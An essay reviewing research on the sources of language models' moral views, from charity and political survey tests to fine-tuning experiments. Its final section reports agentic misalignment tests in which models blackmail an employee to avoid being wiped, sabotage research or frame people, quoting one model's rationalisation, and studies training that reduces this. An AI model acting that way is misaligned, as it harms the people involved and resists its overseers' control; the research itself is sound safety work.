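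One person scored a single answer to each question and sometimes decided arbitrarily what counted as a separate cause. Five days later, the tester added a caveat that the results depended more on the prompt than the post had suggested. The tester's mother, who gives mostly to local and Catholic charities, had asked a similar question in her own words. She addressed each model by name and asked what it would do with the money, rather than where it would give it. The free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scored 1, 2 and 0. The tester attributed most of the difference to the weaker free version of ChatGPT, but the new wording also made the answers less like effective altruism.

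Other readers tried prompts further from the original. One wrote to Gemini as a parent whose son had just been to hospital and who felt they should be doing more for others, and the replies contained nothing like effective altruism. Another asked Claude about Jewish and Muslim charitable giving and found that roughly one paragraph in six recommended the kind of charity effective altruism favors. A third asked several chatbots to distribute a million dollars, and none gave anything to animals.

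Models' political answers seem steadier. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a study in which 16 leading models took the same political test dozens of times. Fifteen consistently scored on the left, and changing the wording and order of the questions hardly affected the results. The wording of an open question about charity can probably suggest an answer more easily.

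*What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) also reports substantial agreement across model families about which causes deserve priority, based on a more recent exploratory test that included questions on philanthropic funding. The models disagreed more sharply about how much authority humans should keep over AI, and Anthropic's models stood out on that question. Companies have strong reasons to train their models on human authority over AI and less reason to care which charities the models prefer, so differences are more likely to emerge on the first subject.

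### Comparisons with the public

To compare models with the public, researchers have mostly used questionnaires from psychology and social science. Some of these come from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed to explain moral disagreement. According to the theory, people's moral intuitions concern care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. American liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives give loyalty, authority and sanctity about as much weight as those two.

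In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 one-sentence scenarios that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In another, a girl disobeys her father by taking the car after her curfew. The models rated how wrong each act was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

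The models broadly agreed with the public about which kinds of wrong are worse. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models differed more from the public than the smaller ones did. Kirgis compared the models with only one human sample, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current models.

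No ethicists rated Kirgis's scenarios, so a model's distance from the public doesn't show that it is close to philosophers. English-speaking philosophers lean well to the left, so they might also be lenient about the disloyal employee, but so might many journalists, programmers and civil servants. The results fit a model that learned from educated liberals in general at least as well as they fit one that learned from moral philosophers.

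Comparisons between countries have the same limitation, but they suggest that a model doesn't just adopt the values of the country where its developers work. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models to a moral foundations questionnaire and to the World Values Survey, which researchers have long used to compare attitudes across countries. The Chinese models still reflected American values when their answers were compared with those of people in China and the United States. Chinese developers probably use much of the same English-language text as American ones, and some may also train on the output of American models.

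Readers of the effective altruism post also got much the same answers when they tried its questions on three Chinese models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They asked in English, however, and one of them pointed out that prompting in Chinese might produce different answers. The ethics of eating meat would be a good test, because philosophers in China are much more accepting of eating meat than their English-speaking colleagues.

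The evidence is mixed on how much the language of a survey question affects a model's answers. IT Brief describes work on models' cultural leanings by a team led by Atari. The team repeated its analysis with newer models and with survey questions in Spanish, and the results barely changed. A Russian study, which Герцен summarises in the news magazine article *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, found that the language of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Both findings could be right, since English and Spanish text may be culturally closer than English and Russian text.

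### Where the answers come from

A model's recommendation to give up meat could come from at least four sources. Moral philosophers have argued for giving up meat since the 1970s. Doctors, climate campaigners and cookery writers have also argued for it, and they produce far more web pages. The people who rate a model's replies in post-training may prefer the ones that seem kind. Finally, asking whether eating animals is permissible already suggests that it might not be.

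These explanations all predict the same answer, so the answer does little to distinguish between them. Suppose a model that learned about meat mainly from philosophers would favour vegetarianism 80% of the time, and one that learned from the rest of the web would favour it 75% of the time. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, that answer would raise the probability that the model learned mainly from philosophers only from 50% to about 52%.

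Questions on which the possible sources disagree, or which only one of them discusses, are more informative. A good example from Freeborn's results is the question of which normative concept is the most basic. Some philosophers explain what is valuable in terms of what we have reason to do, while others explain reasons in terms of value. Northeastern University reports that the models favoured reasons over value, in contrast to philosophers. Almost nobody outside academic philosophy writes about this question, so a model with a settled preference probably got it from the ethics literature, unless it was only reacting to the wording. The models' disagreement with the polled philosophers doesn't count against this, because philosophers who treat reasons as basic may publish more.

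Answers to a question from decision theory suggest the opposite. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Philosophers lean towards taking both boxes, by 39% to 31%. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a writer from the rationalist forum LessWrong asks why academic decision theorists and those on the forum disagree so much. A reader of the effective altruism post reports that Claude and Grok tend to favour functional decision theory, which is popular among rationalists and recommends taking only the closed box. This is one reader's impression, but if it is correct, forum posts have influenced these models more than journal articles have, at least on this subject.

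The answers about charity could come from web text in an even simpler way. One reader argued that people rarely ask where to give money without already having a cause in mind, and that most web text on the question comes from effective altruists. A model that gave the most common answer would then sound like an effective altruist without having any general commitment to the movement. The failed attempt with the parent's message fits this explanation, because many other kinds of people write about a child's visit to hospital. The tester replied that the question never mentioned doing the most good, so a model could have answered that it would give to AI research because it is an AI, or to whatever its makers cared about. The tester is right that other answers were possible, but that doesn't show they are common in the training data.

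The tester also doubted that developers sympathetic to effective altruism were responsible, because Claude's answers were no closer to it than those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is reasonable evidence against a deliberate effort by one company, but weaker evidence about the role of post-training in general, since companies use similar methods and may hire similar people to rate replies. Grok's answers suggest that a developer can influence a model's views, since they emphasised space exploration and the search for truth, in line with the stated mission of its maker, xAI.

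The boundary between academic ethics and other web text is unclear. Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child appeared in a journal and has since spread to newspapers, lectures, charity websites and forum posts. A model could learn it without being trained on Singer's own writing. If a developer removed every ethics journal from the training data, the model might therefore still learn many of the philosophers' conclusions and miss mainly the objections, which spread less widely.

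Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it can show whether a view comes from pretraining or post-training. If both favour vegetarianism equally, pretraining is enough to explain the view, but if only the assistant does, something in post-training produced it. Marks and colleagues describe a coin-flip test that made this comparison for a preference between tasks.

Opinions are harder to compare in this way because a base model continues a questionnaire as whoever seems to be filling it in, whether a farmer or a philosophy student. Researchers would have to average its answers over many contexts. Post-training can also magnify a slight leaning until it looks like a new conviction. Under the DPO formula above, with the same β, raters who preferred the vegetarian reply only 55% of the time could move a model from even odds to giving that reply 88% of the time. Asking which stage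 the view came from would then be misleading, because the training method would have greatly strengthened a slight preference that came from the raters.

*How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* discusses an older study that measured models' opinions at several stages between text predictor and finished assistant. It interprets one apparently mislabelled chart as showing that larger models mostly respond faster to post-training, and that size has no strong effect on its own. If that is still true, Kirgis's larger models may be further from the public because post-training changed them more, not because greater ability leads to more liberal moral views.

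Kirgis's results are compatible with this. Models from the same company tended to give similar answers, as they would if post-training affected answers differently at each company. Kirgis also suggests that the low ratings for loyalty could be a side effect of training for honesty, since the two values often conflict. But as Kirgis acknowledges, the study can't establish where in training the differences arose, because it tested only finished assistants.

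With a fully open model, researchers can also examine the training data. They can label documents by political slant, measure the balance on each topic at each stage of training, and see whether the model leans the same way. A match would show that the data could have produced the opinion, but not that it did. The people who write web pages and the people who rate a model's answers may well share the same opinions, in which case both stages would push the model in the same direction. A mismatch would be more informative, because a model that leans left on a topic where its pretraining text leans right must have got its view from somewhere else.

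Labels for political slant also wouldn't distinguish an ethicist's article from a newspaper column with the same conclusion. Researchers would need to record each document's author and source, then look for opinions that are common in the ethics literature but rare elsewhere. Philosophy makes up so little of the open collections that its effect could easily go undetected among other influences unless researchers vary the amount of philosophy and ask the questions again.

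## Experiments that train models on philosophers' writing and ethical theories

Researchers can also train a model on chosen material and see how it changes. Shi and Haupt did this with philosophers' survey answers, which record their conclusions but not their arguments. Other experiments have used the works of a single philosopher, everyday cases grouped under the names of moral theories, and short passages about animals. Nobody appears to have trained a model on a broad collection of ethics papers and compared it with a copy trained on something else.

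### Models trained on one author

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, who wrote mostly about consciousness, free will and the mind. The training text was about three million tokens long, and the model went through it four times.

Dennett wrote answers to ten questions, and the researchers collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded outputs that were too short, and two others, but did not select for quality. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, and 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog were right 48% of the time. The 98 people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a philosophy class, were right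 24% of the time, which could easily be luck.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to score 80%. An expert who ruled out three of the five answers and guessed between the other two would score 50%, so the model produced roughly one convincing answer per question.

The experts were judging how closely answers resembled Dennett's, and some of the clues were trivial. They did best on two questions about fellow philosophers, where Dennett used first names and the model mostly used surnames. On whether a robot could have beliefs, only five experts chose Dennett's real answer, while eleven chose one of the model's, probably because Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with some of his early work. In another answer, the model wrote that *Freedom Evolves*, which Dennett published in 2003, would appear next year. It was continuing text as Dennett might have written it in about 2002,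 which is what text prediction rewards.

One question, closer to ethics than the others, was whether animals can suffer. In one of its four answers, the model wrote that chimpanzees very probably can't, and that treating animals humanely is "like saying you should treat a stone well". The experts rated this answer 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett, the joint lowest rating of all 40 answers. Fine-tuning on most of what Dennett had published therefore did not reliably make the model's answers match even Dennett's views. Schwitzgebel and colleagues deny that the model has any opinions about animal suffering.

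GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model would surely imitate Dennett better. But the prompt named Dennett as the speaker, so even a perfect score would show only that the model could write like him when told to.

In *AUTOGEN* (2023), the bioethicists Mann, Earp and colleagues similarly trained GPT-3 on their own papers. They trained one version on each of three authors' academic work and a fourth on all three authors' work combined. The results varied more in quality than ordinary GPT-3's, but many were better in format, style, overall quality and novelty of ideas. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* suggests that doctors could likewise train models on their own research so that the output reflects their values as well as their knowledge. However, none of the improvements that Mann and colleagues list concerns values. A model trained on a bioethicist's papers will probably draft new papers that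 defend that bioethicist's conclusions, but it might still give patients the same advice as it did before the training.

### Everyday cases under the names of theories

Another approach is to train a model on cases labeled with moral verdicts. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. Its five parts cover justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism) and commonsense morality.

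Paid online workers in the US, Canada and Britain wrote and labelled most of the examples, and the longer ones came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Philosophers wrote none of them, despite part names such as deontology and virtue. In the deontology part, a model judges whether excuses are reasonable. If someone asks you to walk the dog, it is reasonable to reply that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs. In the virtue part, the model decides which character traits fit a man who holds a lift door for a stranger. In the utilitarian part, it judges which of two experiences is more pleasant for the person having them.

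That last task never involves weighing one person's gain against another's loss, so it leaves out most of what makes utilitarianism a moral theory. Hendrycks and colleagues also discarded examples the workers disagreed on and avoided subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so the dataset mostly covers what moral philosophers take for granted.

Training on the utilitarian part works by comparison. The model gives each experience a number U, and training lowers

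−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and s₁ is the experience that people found more pleasant. The value of σ acts as the model's probability that people prefer s₁. One trained model gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. The difference of 1.9 amounts to 87% confidence that people would rather have the first cup, although the two are the same. The model also rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident.

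The models that made those errors date from 2020, and the best of them averaged 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder version. Hendrycks and colleagues described the dataset as a way to "measure, but not load, ethical knowledge", and thought it was too small to make models ethical.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used base models to label moral cases without human supervision. Their algorithm searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model. Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and sometimes better. This suggests that the human labels taught the models little about these cases that they had not already learned in pretraining.

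*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence that this knowledge comes from pretraining. It reports that base models already represent care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity distinctly, and attributes this to predicting ordinary web text. Loyalty had the weakest representation, and was also the value on which Kirgis found the widest gap between models and the public, though a weak representation need not lead to a lenient verdict.

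These results make it unlikely that a model needs much academic ethics to learn that cheating a friend is wrong, though philosophers may still have contributed something, since web text contains some philosophy. Disputed cases would be a better test of their influence, but ETHICS mostly leaves them out.

### Rewarding a model for following a theory

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) did use disputed cases, to test whether a model could learn a moral theory from some scenarios and apply it to others it had not seen.

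An and Du began with 680 scenarios from an existing dataset, each with two possible actions, on which human annotators had disagreed about the better choice. For each scenario, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to reason as a utilitarian, then as a deontologist, then as a virtue ethicist, and to choose an action each time. They treated those choices as the correct answers. Claude chose the same action under all three theories in about three-quarters of the scenarios. Its choices differed in the other 171, of which An and Du used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

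An and Du used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model. They first fine-tuned it briefly to teach it the format, then trained a separate copy for each theory. At each step, the copy wrote four answers to a scenario and a program scored them. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the action that Claude had chosen under the theory, lost 1 point for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

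In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. Claude's utilitarian choice was to kill him. Four answers from the copy in utilitarian training might then score as follows:

| Choice | Listed words used | Reward | Compared with the average of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 4 | 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 | +2.9 |
| Kill | 0 | 3.0 | +1.7 |
| Refuse to kill | 7 | −1 + 2 = 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Unclear | 0 | −3.0 | −4.3 |

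The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. An and Du capped the word bonus so that the right vocabulary could never make up for the wrong choice, as the table shows. But when all four answers make the same choice, their rewards can differ only because of vocabulary. If a copy makes the rewarded choice 90% of the time and clearly makes the wrong one otherwise, all four choices will match in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴). As the copy gets better at choosing, a larger share of its remaining training rewards it for sounding like a utilitarian.

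On the 50 unseen scenarios, the scores for utilitarianism and deontology both started at 0.207 and rose to 0.964 and 0.657, respectively. The score for virtue ethics started at 0.586 and only fell. An and Du suggest that training was ineffective because the base model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

These scores are not percentages of correct choices. An and Du converted the share of choices that matched each theory, s, into

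score for a theory = e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the three theories),

where τ is a setting that controls how much the formula magnifies differences. If τ were 0.1, for example, a model that matched the utilitarian choice 75% of the time, the deontological one 33% and the virtuous one 37% would score 0.964 for utilitarianism. They also reported the best score that each copy reached on the test scenarios at any point in training. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then got worse, so its 0.657 is flattering.

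Part of the gain could come from the order in which the actions were listed. Claude's deontological choice was the first of the two actions in 74.7% of scenarios, and its utilitarian choice was the first in 58.5%. If those figures hold for the whole collection, the deontological choice is the first action and the utilitarian choice is the second in nearly two-thirds of the scenarios where the theories disagree. Unless the order changed between scenarios, a model's answers could become much more utilitarian if it learned to pick the second action.

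Even if its results are taken at face value, the experiment provides little evidence about what models learn from philosophers' own writing, because Claude worked from brief summaries of the theories, such as that a utilitarian aims to "produce the most good". The same base model became more utilitarian or more deontological depending on which choices earned points. The procedure doesn't depend on either theory being right, so a developer could also use it to reward an egoist's choices.

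### Principles or resemblances?

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models that do well on new cases are mostly copying the verdicts of similar cases from their training, rather than applying a principle they have learned.

They point out that cases with the same moral feature can have very little else in common. Two of their examples are throwing a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke cannabis. The dataset they used classifies both as subversion of authority. Language models learn the meanings of words from the words that appear around them, and nothing about the words in these two sentences would lead a model to group them.

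In one test, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a small model from 2018, to name the moral foundation behind a situation. In some versions of the task, it learned its training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on new examples. When they increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000, accuracy barely changed on the moral task, although it climbed towards 100% on a comparison task of judging whether a film review is positive.

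Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to judge situations and to write rules of thumb such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs." For each new situation, they sampled training examples and ranked them by how similarly the model represented them to the new situation and how well it had learned them. The model was more likely to repeat outputs from the higher-ranked half of the sample in 91% to nearly 100% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

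The second result is weak evidence. Similar cases often deserve the same verdict, so a model that had learned the principle would show the same pattern. People also reason about morality by comparing cases. The failure to improve with more data is stronger evidence, but the labels may partly explain it. Someone could reasonably file the cannabis example under honesty, and more data won't help a model predict labels that the annotators applied inconsistently.

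Surface features do affect models' verdicts, however. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers added an emotion such as pride or fear to descriptions of moral situations. Across seven models, positive emotions made the models rate acts as more acceptable, and negative emotions made them rate acts as less acceptable. On justice cases from ETHICS, this reversed the ranking of a reasonable and an unreasonable claim up to 20% of the time. Some of this effect could be legitimate, since a person's fear may be a sign that somebody is threatening them. The more capable models were less susceptible, so Liu and colleagues' findings about BERT may not apply to the models people now use.

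Liu and colleagues wrote before *MoralReason* appeared and studied a different kind of training, so their work can't establish what An and Du's copies learned. But their argument suggests a better test than An and Du's, whose training and test scenarios came from the same collection and had the same two-option format. A copy that had learned utilitarianism should also give utilitarian advice about a hospital budget or a will, with no options listed and none of the rewarded words in the question.

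### Hedged and assertive prose

The style of academic ethics might also affect a model, separately from its content. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested ten features of style in writing about animals. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small organisation that wants models to show more compassion, and the experiment was partly meant to help animal advocates write for models.

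Brazilek and Dunn used 1,000 pairs of short passages, each passage about 140 characters long. The two passages in a pair shared a topic, such as an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, and were supposed to differ in only one feature. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another copy on the 100 that lacked it. They did this for two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, with five random seeds each, for 200 training runs in total.

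They then measured the probability that each copy assigned to two prewritten answers to each of 50 questions, such as whether shoppers should switch to cage-free eggs. Both answers acknowledged the animals' suffering in similar words, but only one favored the animals. The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer minus that of the other. The table shows how much each feature changed this score.

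| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.192 | +0.013 (unclear) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039 (unclear) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Set in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
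| First person | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("possibly", "appears to be") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

"Unclear" marks differences that could easily be due to chance. Hedging lowered the score on both models, and moral vocabulary raised it on both.

Before any fine-tuning, both models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's average score was 0.774, meaning that it assigned the wording of that answer about 2.2 times the per-token probability of the alternative. The ratio was about 1.9 after training on hedged passages and about 2.2 after training on their unhedged counterparts. Hedged writing slightly weakened the model's existing preference but did not come close to reversing it. Most of the Llama copies scored lower than Llama had before fine-tuning, including many trained on passages with the supposedly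 helpful features.

If the effect carries over to ethics papers, a philosopher who writes that eating meat "seems, other things being equal, difficult to justify" will influence a model less than a campaigner who calls it cruel. But ethics papers also contain a lot of moral vocabulary and little sensory detail, both of which were associated with higher scores. These results don't show the net effect, because Brazilek and Dunn never tested the features in combination.

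Their hedges also differed from those of philosophers. In the published example, the writer is unsure whether there is an animal in the shaft, whereas philosophers hedge about whether an act is wrong. Some pairs also differ in more than style. One passage states a moral duty to free trapped animals, while its partner describes a protocol for avoiding obstruction and contamination, so the two give different reasons for the rescue.

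The answers used for scoring have a more basic problem. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tended to be more direct and that the others made more concessions. Training on blunt sentences may make blunt sentences more probable, whatever they are about. The results for evaluative adjectives also suggest this. In the published example, the adjectives praise a crew member's "impressive" speed and competence, which has little to do with animals, yet on Llama they raised the score almost as much as moral vocabulary did. To tell whether training favours pro-animal answers or just blunt ones, a tester could pair a hedged answer in favour of the animals with a blunt one against them.

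In an earlier version of the experiment, Brazilek and Dunn measured how well each copy predicted text about animal welfare, and found strong effects for moral vocabulary and hedging. These effects nearly vanished once both passages in each pair contained similar numbers of words about animal welfare. The copies had mostly become better at predicting those words, rather than more sympathetic to animals.

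All five repetitions used the same passages, so they show that the results don't depend on the random seed, but not that another 100 hedged passages would have the same effect. The models are small, and each training set was only about 14,000 characters, shorter than a journal article.

### What a matched comparison would need

One hobby experiment came closer to the right design by training tiny models on either moral classics or adventure novels. But the two kinds of book differ in vocabulary, period and plot as well as moral content, and any of these could cause a difference between the models.

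A better comparison would keep the academic style and change the subject. Researchers could continue training two copies of an open base model, one on ethics papers and the other on papers about metaphysics or the philosophy of language, matched for length, date and amount of hedging. They could train a third copy on the ethicists' conclusions, stated plainly without the arguments. If the first and third copies changed in the same way, the first would have learned the ethicists' conclusions but nothing from their arguments.

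The training should take a manageable amount of compute. The philosophy papers in the Common Pile would come to about 275 million tokens if each has roughly 10,000, a small fraction of Olmo 3's midtraining. Choosing the tests is harder, because questions in a philosopher's vocabulary would favour the copy trained on the most moral philosophy.

The researchers would also need to test the copies again after turning them into assistants, because that training could remove the effect of the moral philosophy before anyone uses the model. Brazilek and Dunn cite a 2026 experiment by Brazilek and Juliana Seawell in which midtraining made a model more compassionate towards animals, but later training for helpfulness undid some of the change.

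## Experiments that train models on documents explaining values

AI companies and safety researchers have trained models on other kinds of text about values and then tested how the models behaved. Most of these texts are synthetic documents or conversations about how an AI should behave. These experiments are the strongest evidence that training on text about values can change a model's behavior, because the researchers chose the texts and compared otherwise similar models.

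### A test in which doing right has a cost

Several of these experiments use the agentic misalignment test, which Anthropic published in 2025. It gives a model the job of handling email for a fictional company, along with a goal such as serving American interests. The emails show that the company's leaders have changed direction, that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him or accept its replacement. Other scenarios let the model leak company data, sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or put an employee in danger.

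Nobody asks the model to do anything wrong. It comes across the opportunity while working, and behaving well means giving up its goal.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model conceded that using an affair as leverage was "an ethical gray area", then argued that a shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests. This looks like rationalisation in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's sense, with the goal of serving those interests providing the motive and the vague category of "gray area" providing the opportunity.

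The company and its staff are invented, which limits what the test can show. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as science fiction would. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. This fits the persona account, which holds that post-training shapes one particular character.

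### Good examples with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, investigated what kind of training would stop this behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first had Claude generate a large number of scenarios like those in the test. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well and fine-tuned the model on them. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though every transcript showed an assistant turning down a temptation very similar to the ones in the test.

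Next, the researchers changed how the assistant explained itself. While generating new responses, they added instructions to the prompt stating, for instance, that the assistant strongly opposed deception and would argue openly against an unjust rule but leave the final decision to humans. They removed these instructions before training the model on the responses, which now contained more reasoning about ethics. The best set of instructions reduced misconduct to about 3%.

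Finally, they replaced the scenarios with requests for advice, in which the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In the published example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act with less human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff. The assistant suggests ways to speed up approval but won't recommend a number, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

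| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on the advice also did best overall in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

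Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than demonstrations alone. That seems to describe the results correctly, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The added instructions also changed what the assistant was committed to, including deference to human decisions, which is much of what the test measures. Some of the less effective responses also already gave moral reasons. In one, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity". The experiment therefore compares a little ethical reasoning with a lot of it, and the content of the reasoning also differs somewhat.

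The advice data's effect depended heavily on Claude rewriting each draft answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a long statement of how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Without that rewrite, training on the same kind of conversation left misconduct at 19%, hardly better than no extra training. Training on discussions of moral dilemmas was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came from what the assistant concluded or how well it explained itself.

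The advice is closer to applied ethics than any other text in these experiments. A person faces a hard choice between conflicting considerations, and someone reasons carefully about them. But the assistant in the published example never mentions a moral theory. The moral question is also close to the one in the test, which is whether to respect human oversight when it gets in the way of a worthwhile goal, so the model was already familiar with the issue at test time, though not with the format.

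### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on synthetic documents before turning the models into assistants. Claude wrote the documents to resemble ordinary text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The documents discussed the constitution or described AIs that live up to it. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a small, general set of conversations.

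Training on a large collection of documents that emphasized uplifting stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% starting rate is higher than 22% at least partly because it measures only blackmail and comes from models with much less training as assistants. Training on a mixture of more than 300 million tokens, with fewer stories, lowered the rate to 25%, and it was still falling as the researchers added text.

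For the first batch of stories, a base model received the constitution and a prompt to write fiction about a superintelligent AI that embodied it. Later stories showed AI characters setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated the characters' thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would be enough.

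The most effective non-fiction documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed Claude's constitution in an open-ended way, like a student's report on a national constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think a model learns more from a discussion of the constitution than from a list of prescriptions. This suggests that academic writing could work well too, since it also consists of discussion. However, none of the document sets they describe is ordinary moral philosophy, and even the imitation academic papers were about the constitution.

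A model could learn to recite a document about values without adopting those values. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues tested a range of experimental models with factual questions about the constitution and open-ended questions about values, and measured how often they resorted to blackmail. The models that did better on the factual questions also gave open-ended answers closer to the constitution and blackmailed less often. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved memory and conduct separately, which would produce the same correlation. The large fall in blackmail is better evidence that the models did more than memorise, since the constitution doesn't directly mention the situations in the test.

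Adoption was still incomplete. Claude gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which should get the same answer. The gap remained when the fine-tuning data included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the Claude character. The gap would probably be wider for the ethics literature, because a model can learn what Kantians think from thousands of articles without anything in them implying that the model is a Kantian.

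The researchers also checked whether later training would erase the effect. They took several versions of a small Claude model, some of which had trained on the constitutional documents, and gave each the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless responses. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. This was a fairly weak test, because the reinforcement learning encouraged similar behavior to the documents.

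### How documents change the lesson of later examples

Documents can also affect what a model learns from the examples that follow. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two model specs, which are documents like the constitution that describe how a model should behave. Both specs state that the model should prefer certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One bases these preferences on a liking for affordable things and the other on a liking for American things.

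Researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about each of two specs, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations mentioned none of these subjects.

The Bayesian picture of training helps to explain why. For two values A and B that a model might have,

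odds of A over B after the examples = odds before × P(examples | A) / P(examples | B).

Someone who likes affordable things and someone who likes American things would pick the same cheeses, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds remain what they were after training on the documents. Each copy still showed its value more strongly after the cheese conversations than after the documents alone. A preference for cream cheese is some evidence that a model has one of the two values rather than neither.

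Li and colleagues then applied the method to the agentic misalignment test. Their spec for this test explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on the Buddhist philosophy of impermanence to encourage calm about the parts of the model's existence that won't last. They trained the model first on documents about the spec, then on simple one-turn conversations consistent with it.

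| Model | Before | Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to this result. But with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. The documents may mainly reduce the number of example conversations needed, at least for that model and on a test this easy to saturate.

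The passages on impermanence come closest in these experiments to a contribution from a philosophical tradition, but the borrowing was selective. The spec used an idea about human attachment to make an AI less likely to resist replacement, which didn't require discussing disputes among Buddhist thinkers about what the doctrine means. Li and colleagues don't report a version of the spec without these passages, so nobody can tell how much they contributed.

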